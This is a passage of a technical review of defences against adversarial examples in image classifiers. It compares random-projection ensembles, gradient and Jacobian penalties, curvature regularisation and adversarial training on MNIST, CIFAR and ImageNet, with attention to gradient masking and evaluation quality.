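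The thesis suggests that the ensemble stays robust because random projection nearly preserves the distances between images, as the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma states. This is doubtful because, if the sizes are side lengths, a projection of size 8 has only 64 values, far fewer than the lemma requires for the MNIST training set, yet size 8 gave the best results under PGD. Preserving distances would also help the attacker, since $R_j(x+\delta) = R_jx + R_j\delta$ and the projection would therefore preserve the length of the perturbation too. The ensemble is more likely protected because the new classifiers have different gradients, so a perturbation aimed at the baseline reaches them in a fairly harmless direction.

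Because the projected classifiers do not depend on one another, they can be trained in parallel. Carbone and colleagues report that training takes about as long as the baseline, or less time when there are few projections. At inference, however, the ensemble must run $p+1$ networks for each image.

### Consistency across attacks

The thesis discusses the "transferability" of the two defences, meaning how well each works against different kinds of attack. The term does not refer to transferred attacks here. Carbone argues that adversarial training tends to overfit the attack used in training, while the random-projection methods use no attack and so have none to overfit. The thesis includes no experiments designed to test this argument, but the MNIST results are relevant to it.

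Across the four attacks, the lowest accuracy is 60.30% for the ensemble with 15 projections of size 8 and 52.39% for the best penalised network. The best comparison network, trained on PGD images, falls to 44.60%, and the one trained on C&W images falls to 3.85%. The random-projection methods are thus more consistent than networks trained on one fixed set of altered images, although four of the six penalised networks score below 44.60% on their worst attack. The advantage may also not hold against adversarial training that regenerates its examples, which might overfit much less.

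The experiments do not properly test the claim that neither method depends on the attacker's norm. The only attack that minimises ℓ2 distance is DeepFool, and its images transferred so poorly that almost every network withstood them.

### An earlier method with an undefended control

Nguyen, Erfani and colleagues had already used random projections against transferred attacks in *Training Robust Models Using Random Projection*, and their experiment includes the control missing from the later work. Their "random projection regularizer" trains a single network on the original dataset and on copies scrambled by fixed random matrices, without reducing the number of dimensions. An extra input number identifies the version, and there is no gradient penalty. To classify a new image, the method averages the network's predictions over all versions of the image.

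Nguyen and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half. They trained a source network on one half and several target networks, with a different architecture, on the other. The attack took one step along the source network's loss gradient. The step's ℓ2 length was a fixed fraction of the image's. At 20%, the step is about 1.9 long for a typical digit, far shorter than the 8.4 that an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 allows. The table gives error rates, so lower is better.

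| Network | Clean images | Attack at 10% | Attack at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 1.94% | 29.62% | 75.50% |
| Target, undefended | 2.68% | 17.58% | 54.40% |
| Target, dropout | 2.11% | 15.59% | 42.55% |
| Ten separate networks, one per version | 2.59% | 12.71% | 50.73% |
| Target, 10 versions | 2.12% | 9.81% | 32.80% |
| Target, 20 versions | 2.07% | 9.02% | 30.38% |

Training on 20 versions brings the error at 20% about 45 points below the source network's. The undefended target's error is already 21 points below the source's because the attack was aimed at another network, so only the remaining 24 points can be credited to the defence. If a similar split held for Carbone and colleagues' experiments, much of the improvement over their baseline would not come from random projections.

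The ten separate networks are the closest precedent for the RP-Ensemble, and they did little better than the undefended target against the stronger attack. Sharing one set of weights across all versions was much more effective. The comparison with the RP-Ensemble is imperfect because its projections reduce the number of dimensions and the attacks differ. Still, the separate networks' weak result is a reason to doubt that training separate classifiers on random projections gives much robustness by itself.

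Random projection also protected models built from decision trees, which have no loss gradient for an attacker to follow. A random forest misclassified 68.03% of the adversarial images made on the source network at the 20% level, and ten projections lowered its error rate to 17.04%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the effect to obfuscation, since projection changes the direction of the perturbation and their attacker does not know the target's internal parameters. An attacker who knew the projection matrices could account for them.

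This experiment used only fully connected networks. Nguyen and colleagues warn that random projection destroys the relation between neighbouring pixels that convolutional networks depend on. They propose either using a projection that preserves local structure or placing the projection layer after the convolutional layers. *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* later proposed a defence that replaces some of the convolutional filters. The RP-Ensemble applies copies of a convolutional network directly to scrambled images. This may be why it loses so much accuracy on CIFAR-10, where recognising an object depends more on local detail than recognising a digit does.

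### Direct attacks in the thesis

The thesis also reports direct attacks, but on other kinds of model. One experiment used 1,000 MNIST test images to compare a single network with an ensemble of 100 networks that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training data. The single network's accuracy fell from 97.69% on clean images to 21.19% under FGSM and 1.45% under PGD. When the attacks targeted the whole ensemble, its accuracy fell from 99.4% to 20.6% and 0.3% respectively, so voting gave no protection.

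A Bayesian network in the same comparison had a clean accuracy of 96.1% and kept 90.0% under FGSM and 89.8% under PGD. Carbone also tested Bayesian networks on Fashion MNIST. The thesis names this dataset when introducing the two random-projection methods but gives no results for them on it. With a budget of 0.1, random noise disturbed the Bayesian networks' predictions more than FGSM or PGD did. An attack that uses the gradient should beat random noise, so this result is a warning sign of gradient masking. Carbone also tried ZOO, an attack that uses only a model's predictions, which was much less effective on Bayesian networks than on ordinary ones. This is some evidence of real robustness, but ZOO estimates slopes from small changes in the predictions, so a very flat loss would hinder it too.

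The same kind of direct test would have been easy to run on the random-projection models. A network trained with the RP-Regularizer is an ordinary network, so PGD works on it without modification. The RP-Ensemble uses fixed matrices, and the chain rule gives the gradient of its total probability for class $y$:

$$\nabla_x p_g(y\,|\,x) + \sum_{j=1}^{p} R_j^\top\, \nabla p_j(y\,|\,R_j x)$$

Each PGD step would need one backward pass through each of the $p+1$ networks. Neither publication reports such an attack on either method.

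## White-box tests of gradient penalties on small images

Carbone and colleagues computed their attacks only on undefended networks, but others have directly attacked networks trained with gradient penalties. Their results are most relevant to $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, which on average equals the loss-gradient penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez. On CIFAR-10, penalties give some robustness to white-box attacks. But in the most thorough test, an adversarially trained network was more accurate than the best penalised one on both clean and attacked images, and the penalty's main advantage was faster training.

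### One-step attacks

Ross and Doshi-Velez trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, greyscale SVHN and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For each dataset they compared an undefended network with three defended ones, which used the squared ℓ2 penalty, defensive distillation, or training on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.3. They computed FGSM perturbations on each of the four networks and tried them on all four, which tested every network against both white-box and transferred attacks.

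On all three datasets, the penalised network withstood perturbations from the other networks well. The FGSM-trained network was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, and the penalised one was generally better at larger budgets. But perturbations computed on the penalised network itself fooled it, and they fooled the other three networks just as well. This may be partly because Ross and Doshi-Velez chose λ for robustness to transferred attacks rather than white-box ones. They used the value that gave the highest accuracy on transferred FGSM images, provided the network stayed at least 97% as accurate on clean ones.

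On SVHN they also combined the penalty with FGSM training, and the resulting network was the most robust to white-box FGSM and to perturbations from ordinary networks. Perturbations from a network trained with the penalty alone still fooled it, which suggests that the white-box attack was not working properly.

Accuracy under attack is also misleading when a perturbation changes what an image shows. Ross and Doshi-Velez noticed that strong attacks on penalised networks often turned one digit into a plausible picture of another, and they tested this with 11 people. The MNIST images came from JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, and the SVHN images came from a repeated version of FGSM aimed at a chosen wrong class. All the images had been misclassified by the networks they were made to attack.

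| Network attacked | MNIST: people chose the attacker's class | SVHN: people chose the attacker's class |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Penalised | 16.4% | 46.3% |

If people also read the altered image as the attacker's class, the network has not made a meaningful error. The penalised networks may therefore be somewhat more robust than their accuracy suggests. However, the study was small, and its networks were trained more briefly and with a different form of gradient penalty than those in the main experiments.

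### How a penalty could mask gradients

Gradient masking is a particular worry because the penalty shrinks the input gradients that FGSM and PGD follow. Training can shrink these gradients without moving any decision boundary, through saturation or by creating a small flat region around each image.

Masking can also be purely numerical. If the loss gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, its sign is also zero, and FGSM returns the image unchanged. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that this happened with most images when they attacked their distilled networks for MNIST and notMNIST. These networks seemed robust to adversarial examples generated from themselves, but perturbations generated from any other network fooled them.

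Hoffman and colleagues demonstrated the same problem by changing the softmax. They trained a distilled network with its logits divided by 100. The network appeared robust to FGSM and PGD when they attacked it without that division, but it was fragile when they restored it. The division changed only the gradient available to the attack, not the network's decisions. The same check is easy to run on any hardened pre-trained classifier.

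Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list several signs of masking in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A transferred or other black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails to fool the network on every image.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.
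- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The SVHN network with both defences shows the second sign, but the network trained with the penalty alone does not, since the perturbations that fooled it were generated using that same network.

When a defence masks gradients, Athalye and co-authors require an adaptive attack, such as one that replaces a useless gradient with an approximation. Carlini and co-authors add in their 2019 guidelines that an evaluation should include at least one attack that uses no gradients, run iterative attacks until further steps stop helping, and count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. These requirements are fairly easy to meet for a gradient penalty, because it adds no components to the trained network.

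### Adding the penalty after ordinary training

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) ran the early experiment closest to hardening a pre-trained classifier, in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. They first trained a network normally until its accuracy was high. They then continued training, with all weights trainable, and added a penalty on $\|J\|_F$, the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian.

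Their reasoning starts from the distance to a decision boundary. If the logits were exactly linear, the shortest ℓ2 change that makes class $k$ overtake the correct class $y$ would be

$$d_k = \frac{z_y - z_k}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_2}$$

The difference between two rows of the Jacobian can never be longer than $\sqrt2\,\|J\|_F$. The distance to the nearest wrong class is therefore at least

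$$\frac{\min_{k\neq y}(z_y - z_k)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|J\|_F}$$

A smaller Jacobian increases this distance unless the gap between the logits shrinks equally fast. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Jacobian norm from 0.14 to 0.0315, a factor of 4.4, but the measured distance to an adversarial example grew by a factor of only 1.7, so the gap evidently shrank too. Judging robustness by the fall in the Jacobian norm can therefore greatly overstate the gain.

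Jakubovitz and Giryes measured that distance by running DeepFool on the defended network. The table gives clean accuracy and the average length of the DeepFool perturbation as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 length, so a larger distance means a more robust network. The cross-Lipschitz penalty acts on the difference between the gradients of each pair of logits. It was too slow to run on CIFAR-100, which has 4,950 such pairs.

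| Training | MNIST clean | MNIST distance | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.08 | 20.67 | 88.79 | 1.21 | 59.64 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial training | 99.03 | 22.38 | 88.88 | 1.23 | 60.67 | 1.23 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 99.25 | 23.43 | 88.56 | 1.43 | 62.55 | 0.76 |
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | 98.64 | 29.03 | 88.91 | 2.08 | – | – |
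| Jacobian penalty | 98.44 | 34.24 | 89.16 | 3.42 | 59.20 | 1.55 |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 98.00 | 36.29 | 88.49 | 6.03 | 60.38 | 3.34 |

The Jacobian penalty increased the distance by a factor of 1.7 on MNIST, 2.8 on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on CIFAR-100, and changed clean accuracy by less than one point on each dataset. The loss-gradient penalty, which $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$ estimates, increased the distance by only 13% to 25%. Saturation may explain part of the difference, because it shrinks the loss gradient but not the Jacobian. Penalty strength may also matter, since the published sweeps of λ cover only the Jacobian penalty and the other penalties may not have been tested at their best settings.

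DeepFool has an advantage over FGSM here because high confidence alone cannot mask its gradients. It uses ratios of logit gaps to logit gradients, which do not change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. However, it stops at the first adversarial example it finds, so the distances in the table are upper bounds on the distance to the nearest one.

The absolute distances on CIFAR-10 are small. A photograph of medium brightness has an ℓ2 length of about 30, so the Jacobian penalty increased the average distance from roughly 0.4 to 1.0. Changing every pixel value by 8/255 moves an image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.7. PGD with that limit would probably still fool the penalised network on many images, but Jakubovitz and Giryes did not run PGD.

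Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested the Jacobian penalty against FGSM and JSMA. Under FGSM, it gave higher accuracy than any of the rival defences on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Under JSMA, it again beat them on CIFAR-10, but the loss-gradient penalty did better on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes attribute this to a mismatch of norms. Changing $n$ pixels by an amount $A$ each produces a perturbation with ℓ2 norm $\sqrt{n}\,|A|$, so a network that resists perturbations with a large ℓ2 norm may still misclassify an image when a few pixels change by a large amount.

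On MNIST, all three penalties worked slightly better when added after ordinary training than when applied from the start. With the Jacobian penalty, clean accuracy rose from 98.35% to 98.44% and the distance from 32.89% to 34.24% of the image's length. With the loss-gradient penalty, accuracy rose from 99.25% to 99.44% and the distance from 23.43% to 24.03%. Jakubovitz and Giryes report similar results for the two CIFAR datasets. The differences are small, and the second phase may have helped only by adding more training. But none of these results suggests that starting from an ordinary trained network is a disadvantage.

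On MNIST, the table compares the Jacobian penalty added afterwards with the other two penalties applied from the start. This favours the Jacobian penalty slightly, but not nearly enough to change the ranking.

The comparison with adversarial training is less reliable. Jakubovitz and Giryes mixed perturbed images into each minibatch, and on MNIST, training with 50% DeepFool images made the network less robust than the undefended one. The PGD training of Mądry and colleagues is a much stronger baseline. The most interesting result may be in the last row, where the two methods together increased the CIFAR-10 distance fivefold.

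A stronger penalty would have increased robustness on CIFAR-10 with a moderate loss of clean accuracy. Raising λ from 0.5 to 2 increased the distance from 3.42% to 4.83% of the image's length and reduced clean accuracy from 89.16% to 86.30%. Raising λ further to 5 reduced both, to 4.60% and 81.46%. Similarly, on MNIST, raising λ above 0.1 steadily reduced clean accuracy without increasing the distance.

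### Iterative attacks on networks with a Jacobian penalty

Hoffman and colleagues used the same kind of penalty, estimated by randomly projecting the network's outputs, but applied it from the start of training and tested it with PGD and C&W. Their PGD attack moved each pixel by one grey level per step, up to a limit of 32 grey levels on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. They repeated the training five times for each setting, which none of the studies above did.

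On MNIST, the Jacobian penalty alone beat adversarial training under both attacks, and the two together did better still. But the adversarial training used FGSM with a random budget of at most 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, while the PGD test allowed changes more than ten times larger. The result shows that the penalty helps on MNIST, but it is little evidence of how the penalty compares with PGD training at the test budget.

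Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the penalty improved the robustness of both to C&W. Under PGD, the results were mixed when the perturbations were large and the network had both the penalty and adversarial training. They suspect that this is an artefact of PGD, which found adversarial examples further from the original images than C&W did. They also suggest that the penalty simplifies the loss surface that the attacks search. If so, PGD's search would be easier on penalised networks than on others, which is the opposite of gradient masking.

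One observation by Hoffman and colleagues does match a sign of masking. C&W has no fixed limit on distance, so it should eventually fool a network on every image. It fooled the MNIST network and the small CIFAR-10 network on almost every image, but it never succeeded on some images with ResNet-18. They had not tuned the attack for ResNet-18, and an attack that failed to converge would give the same result, so the C&W figures for ResNet-18 probably overstate its robustness.

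They also trained ResNet-18 on ImageNet from scratch, using three penalty strengths with one run each. The penalty again improved robustness to PGD and C&W attacks, but not to random noise. They call these results preliminary.

### Four attacks on the same network

Finlay and Oberman came closest to meeting the evaluation guidelines. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test images with PGD, C&W, the Boundary attack and LogBarrier, and for each image kept the adversarial example closest to the original. The Boundary attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image the network already misclassifies and moves it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. LogBarrier also starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original. A flat region around the original image would hinder PGD at the start, but not these two attacks.

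For ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNeXt-34 with a penalty on the gradient's squared ℓ1 norm, the norm that matches ℓ∞ attacks. For comparison, they trained the same network on seven-step PGD examples at two budgets. The table gives accuracies in per cent, converted from their error rates.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
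| Undefended | 95.64 | 29.18 | 1.06 | 2.1 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.55 | 75.08 | 29.59 | 5.2 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 90.98 | 81.53 | 41.31 | 5.2 |
| PGD training at 2/255 | 93.83 | 83.20 | 46.10 | 10.8 |
| PGD training at 8/255 | 83.67 | 77.14 | 53.98 | 12.1 |

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the stronger penalty raised accuracy under attack from 1% to 41%. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this gain, because one of the attacks uses no gradients.

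Finlay and Oberman describe the penalty as competitive with adversarial training, which they put ahead by about 5%. That figure fits the network adversarially trained at 2/255, which beat the more strongly penalised network by 2.9 points on clean images, 1.7 at a budget of 2/255 and 4.8 at 8/255. The penalty therefore had no advantage on these measures, although the 1.7-point difference is within the sampling error for 1,000 images. The network adversarially trained at 8/255 was 12.7 points ahead of the penalised network at that budget, but 7.3 points behind it on clean images. The penalised network took about half as long to train as either adversarially trained network.

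The penalty did better in the ℓ2 norm. A squared ℓ2 penalty with λ = 1 gave an average distance to the nearest adversarial example of 0.81, compared with 0.12 for the undefended network and 0.74 for PGD training at 8/255. The penalised network's clean accuracy was 79.7%, four points below the PGD-trained network's. The comparison favours the penalty because the PGD training used ℓ∞ attacks, while the test measured ℓ2 distance.

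PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, but one of the other three attacks found it for what Finlay and Oberman call a significant portion. PGD alone would therefore have overestimated the robustness of at least some of these networks. Finlay and Oberman do not break this down by network, which would directly test for masking by showing whether PGD fell short more often on the penalised ones.

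Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer, provides another kind of evidence. The size of the majority determines an ℓ2 distance within which no attack can change that answer. The smoothed version of the network trained with the squared ℓ2 penalty had a certified accuracy of 53% at a distance of 0.25 and 37% at 0.5. The smoothed undefended network had 10% and 8%, no better than guessing. Masking cannot produce a certificate, so this is good evidence that the penalty does more than hide gradients. However, the certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network as it would normally be used. Networks trained specifically for smoothing did better, with the best reaching 74% and 57%.

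Finlay and Oberman trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet with a squared ℓ2 penalty. They report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes.

| ImageNet network | Clean, top-5 | Budget 2/255 | Budget 8/255 | Hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.06 | 9.79 | 1.06 | 20.3 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.1 | 92.34 | 29.44 | 2.47 | 32.6 |
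| Penalty, λ = 1 | 89.74 | 47.21 | 4.07 | 33.9 |

The penalty helped considerably at 2/255 but hardly at all at 8/255, which is twice the usual ImageNet budget. These results use top-5 accuracy, a lenient measure because an attack succeeds only if it pushes the true class out of the top five. The penalty also did not use the gradient norm that matches ℓ∞ attacks. Finlay and Oberman did not compare against an adversarially trained ImageNet network because multi-step training would have taken too long.

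The other studies fall short of the guidelines in different ways. Ross and Doshi-Velez relied mainly on one-step attacks for their accuracy figures, and Jakubovitz and Giryes used neither PGD nor a gradient-free attack. Hoffman and colleagues ran two strong iterative attacks and compared them carefully, but both attacks follow gradients. All these studies also predate AutoAttack. Adversarial training has since advanced a long way, and the best CIFAR-10 networks now keep more than 70% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. That progress came with much larger networks and extra training images, so the gap between that accuracy and the 41% in the table does not reflect the method alone.

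### Penalising curvature

A slope penalty may leave the loss curved, so that it is flat at the image and steep nearby. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors answered this objection in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (2018). They observed that adversarial training makes the loss surface around each image much less curved, and asked whether reducing the curvature directly would have the same effect. Their method, known as CURE, penalises the change in the loss gradient over a short step:

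$$\big\|\nabla_x L(x+hv) - \nabla_x L(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector based on the sign of the loss gradient, and $h$ is the step length. If the loss were exactly linear, the gradient would be the same at both points and the CURE penalty would be zero, however steep the slope. CURE therefore keeps the tangent plane accurate, while the ordinary gradient penalty keeps it flat, so the two control different terms in the error of a defence.

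Suppose the slope in direction $v$ is nearly zero at the image but jumps to 100 a short distance away. The ordinary penalty on that slope is nearly zero, whereas CURE adds about 10,000 if the step $hv$ reaches the steep region. CURE also misses the steep region if the step is too short or the region lies in another direction.

One CIFAR-10 network trained with CURE had a clean accuracy of 83.1% and a reported accuracy of 41.4% under PGD at 8/255. Its accuracy fell to 38.5% in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack survey. This three-point drop is modest for that survey, so most of the measured robustness was real. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was about four points more accurate, both on clean images and under PGD. Reducing curvature alone evidently recovers much, but not all, of the benefit of adversarial training.

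Finlay and Oberman's measurements suggest that the two penalties overlap in practice. On CIFAR-10, they estimated the curvature term ω at an ℓ2 distance of 1 to be 3.13 for the undefended network, 0.06 after PGD training at 8/255, 0.50 with the weaker squared ℓ2 penalty, and 0.05 with the stronger one. A strong enough slope penalty, at least in its finite-difference form, thus removed about as much curvature as adversarial training did. An exact gradient penalty, or $\mathcal{R}_{v2}$, might remove less.

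### Random projection inside the network

The white-box evidence on random projections comes from a different defence. In *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (2023), Minjing Dong and Chang Xu replace some of a network's convolutional filters with random ones and train the remaining weights to work with them. Unlike the RP-Regularizer, this defence stays random when the network is in use and has no gradient penalty.

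Dong and Xu combine random filters with adversarial training. An adversarially trained network resists PGD even without random filters, so the robust accuracy of the combination does not measure the filters' contribution. That contribution is the improvement over a network with the same architecture and adversarial training but ordinary filters.

Even that improvement needs careful interpretation if the network draws new filters each time it runs. The attacker then computes the gradient on one set of filters but the perturbation is applied to another, which makes the test partly a transfer attack. A stronger attack averages the gradient over many draws at every step to find a perturbation that harms most versions of the network. Any advantage that survives this attack would be evidence for random filters, but not for the RP-Regularizer, whose trained network is not random.

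### Penalising the most influential pixel

Research on Jacobian penalties has continued. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, penalise the square of

$$\max_i \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}\right)^2}$$

This measures the largest effect that any single pixel value has on the logits. The Frobenius norm instead sums the squared effects of all the pixel values.

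Computing the effect of every pixel value separately would be slow, so they estimate the effects using random signs. They draw a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1, multiply it by the Jacobian and then by the Jacobian's transpose, and multiply the result entry by entry by the original signs. The averages of these entries over several draws approximate the squared effects of the individual pixel values. They then compute the exact effect of the pixel value with the largest average, which removes some of the noise.

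Tests of the penalty used CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and smaller images. The network was a WideResNet-16-10, a shallow but wide design, and the attack was two-step PGD. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack, averaged over three runs.

| Penalty | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 20.2 |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | 13.3 | 20.7 |
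| Most influential pixel value | 14.5 | 23.4 |

The new penalty gained about three points over the undefended network on each dataset. These gains are small, and the attack was weak. PGD can't follow a curved loss well in two steps, and the undefended network still classified 20% of images correctly, so the test was probably not very demanding. More steps could remove the difference or enlarge it.

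The choice of norm is also odd for this purpose. To first order, a penalty on the most influential pixel value corresponds to attacks with an ℓ1 budget, whereas FGSM and PGD usually use an ℓ∞ budget. The penalty should work best against ℓ1 attacks, but Tsyganov and colleagues report only FGSM and PGD for image classifiers.

*DREG* (Martnishn, 2026) penalises the slope of each layer separately and compares this penalty with five alternatives over 960 training runs, with corrupted labels and noisy signals as the difficult conditions. It reports no adversarial results, and Martnishn warns against extending the findings to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

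## Fine-tuning large pre-trained classifiers on ImageNet

Finlay and Oberman's penalty had given an ImageNet network some resistance to perturbations of up to 2/255 but hardly any to those of up to 8/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did much better by fine-tuning a pre-trained transformer. They first measured the loss gradients of public classifiers on 10,000 validation images. The mean ℓ1 gradient norm was 3,892 for an ordinary Swin-B, the base-sized Swin Transformer, and 37 for an adversarially trained Swin-B.

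The table shows all six networks measured. Accuracies are in per cent at a budget of 4/255, and PGD took ten steps. The last two columns give the mean gradient norm for images that the network classified correctly under PGD and for those it misclassified.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Mean norm | Norm, correct under PGD | Norm, wrong under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
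| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.35 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 3,013 | 0.03 | 3,021 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 63.99 | 39.98 | 34.96 | 56.8 | 11.8 | 86.8 |
| Swin-B, ordinary | 84.84 | 2.77 | 0.00 | 3,892 | 546 | 3,983 |
| Swin-B, adversarial | 76.86 | 59.25 | 56.16 | 37.4 | 11.0 | 75.9 |
| Swin-L, ordinary | 86.13 | 2.07 | 0.00 | 2,408 | 286 | 2,453 |
| Swin-L, adversarial | 78.53 | 61.33 | 59.56 | 33.7 | 7.1 | 75.6 |

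Within each network, the images that withstood PGD had much smaller gradients. Part of this difference does not come from the attack, because the last column includes images that the network misclassified before the attack, and such images tend to have large loss gradients. For the adversarially trained Swin-B, they make up 23 of the column's 41 percentage points.

The ordinary ResNet-50 also shows that a small gradient does not always mean robustness. PGD failed on 0.25% of the images, where the mean gradient norm was only 0.03, but AutoAttack fooled the network on all of those images, which suggests that the small gradients came from saturation.

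### The penalty and the training procedure

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then trained a Swin-B to have small gradients, using the objective

$$0.8\,L \;+\; 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{4}{255}, \quad \sigma = 0.225$$

The ℓ1 norm matches ℓ∞ attacks, and it is not squared. The division by σ is needed because the network receives normalised images, which are produced by subtracting an average from each pixel value and dividing by a standard deviation σ of about 0.225. Changing a pixel by ε = 4/255 therefore changes the network's input by ε/σ, or about 0.07. Multiplying this by the gradient norm gives the first-order estimate of how much an attack with budget ε can raise the loss.

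If both weights were 1, the objective would be the estimated loss on attacked images. The actual weights count the estimated rise in loss 1.5 times as much as the clean loss, so to first order they correspond to training against a budget of 6/255.

The procedure was as follows:

1. Load a public Swin-B checkpoint already trained on ImageNet, and leave all its weights free to change.
2. Train for 100 passes through the data with AdamW, an adaptive optimiser, which scales each weight's update according to the recent size of its derivatives.
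3. Start with a learning rate of 0.00001, and raise the weight of the penalty gradually over the first five passes.
4. Keep a running average of the network's weights during training.

The training images contained no adversarial perturbations, but they went through the usual augmentation, which changes colours, erases patches and blends pairs of images.

The slow start matters because the penalty at full weight would initially be far larger than the cross-entropy. With a gradient norm of 3,892, it would be about 326, assuming that the measurement and the objective use the same pixel scale, while the cross-entropy of an accurate classifier is around 1. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed at the penalty strengths needed to compete with adversarial training if the optimiser was non-adaptive or the learning rate was too high. They suggest this is one reason earlier studies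 had little success.

### Accuracy and cost

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same kind of checkpoint with adversarial training, using three-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 4/255. The table gives percentage accuracy, with AutoAttack run at three perturbation budgets.

| Swin-B | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
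| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

At the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, the gradient-norm penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy was 4.5 points at 4/255, 1.2 at 2/255 and 0.4 at 1/255. The results at the two smaller budgets may favour the penalty, since models adversarially trained for those budgets would probably have done better. At larger budgets, up to 32/255, the gap under 100-step PGD widened but stayed below ten points.

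On eight V100 graphics processors, each training batch took 0.75 seconds with ordinary training, 1.85 with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training. The penalty needed 63% of the time of adversarial training. These times are roughly proportional to the number of passes through the network, which is two for ordinary training, five for the penalty, and eight for three PGD steps followed by a weight update. Penalising curvature explicitly seems to need more computation than the gradient-norm penalty. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour, 2026) puts it at about four times that of ordinary training, although the goal there was to stabilise explanations of a network's decisions, not its accuracy under attack.

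Fine-tuning for 100 passes with the penalty takes as long as about 247 ordinary passes, compared with 300 for a full run from scratch. Someone who downloads a classifier and hardens it this way therefore needs computing resources similar to those used to train it.

The balance between clean and robust accuracy depends on the penalty's weight. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues fine-tuned the penalised network for another 30 epochs at several penalty weights, keeping the sum of the classification loss and penalty weights at 2. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy from 51.58% to 52.48% and reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. No other weight they tested gave higher robust accuracy, so a stronger penalty alone did not close the gap with adversarial training.

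The 6.4-point loss of clean accuracy at the original setting is not unusual for a robust network. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 robust ImageNet classifiers with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones had 8.5 points lower clean accuracy on average.

### Why adversarial training keeps a lead

On unaltered images, the loss gradients of both hardened networks have a mean ℓ2 norm of 0.31, down from 28.7 before hardening, and the curvature of the loss is nearly the same in both. But when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved images step by step towards their adversarial versions, the gradient norm and the curvature rose faster in the penalised network. This weakness is expected in theory, because the penalty applies to the slope at only one point. Here the weakness seems to reduce accuracy by a few points at 4/255, and by much less at smaller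 budgets.

They also tried penalising the gradient at altered images. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of four grey levels and training for ten more passes raised robust accuracy from 51.66% (from a second evaluation of the penalised network) to 52.04%. This gain is too small to mean much from one run. The result is relevant to $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$, which measures the gradient at randomly degraded images. It suggests that applying the penalty at randomly altered images helps very little, though the degradation in $\mathcal{R}_{v1}$ is far heavier. In another experiment, they fine-tuned the adversarially trained network for one pass with the penalty at adversarial images, and its robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%.

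The penalised network may also flatten the loss where this brings no benefit. Many of the images it misclassifies have small gradients, whereas the adversarially trained network has large gradients on nearly all of its mistakes. A flat loss around a misclassified image cannot improve robust accuracy, because the prediction is already wrong. But the penalty applies to every training image, so it probably uses some of the network's flexibility on misclassified ones.

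One-step adversarial training did worse than either method. It is equivalent to a gradient penalty to first order, but this equivalence failed at a perturbation size of 4/255. After 57 epochs, a Swin-B trained on FGSM images was 52% accurate under FGSM but only 9.78% accurate under 100-step PGD. The penalised network showed no such collapse in 100 epochs. This is probably because FGSM training uses the loss at only one altered copy of each image, so the network can learn to curve the loss surface so that the loss is low at that point. Curving the surface away from the original image does not reduce the gradient penalty, which depends on the slope at the image itself.

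### Checks for gradient masking

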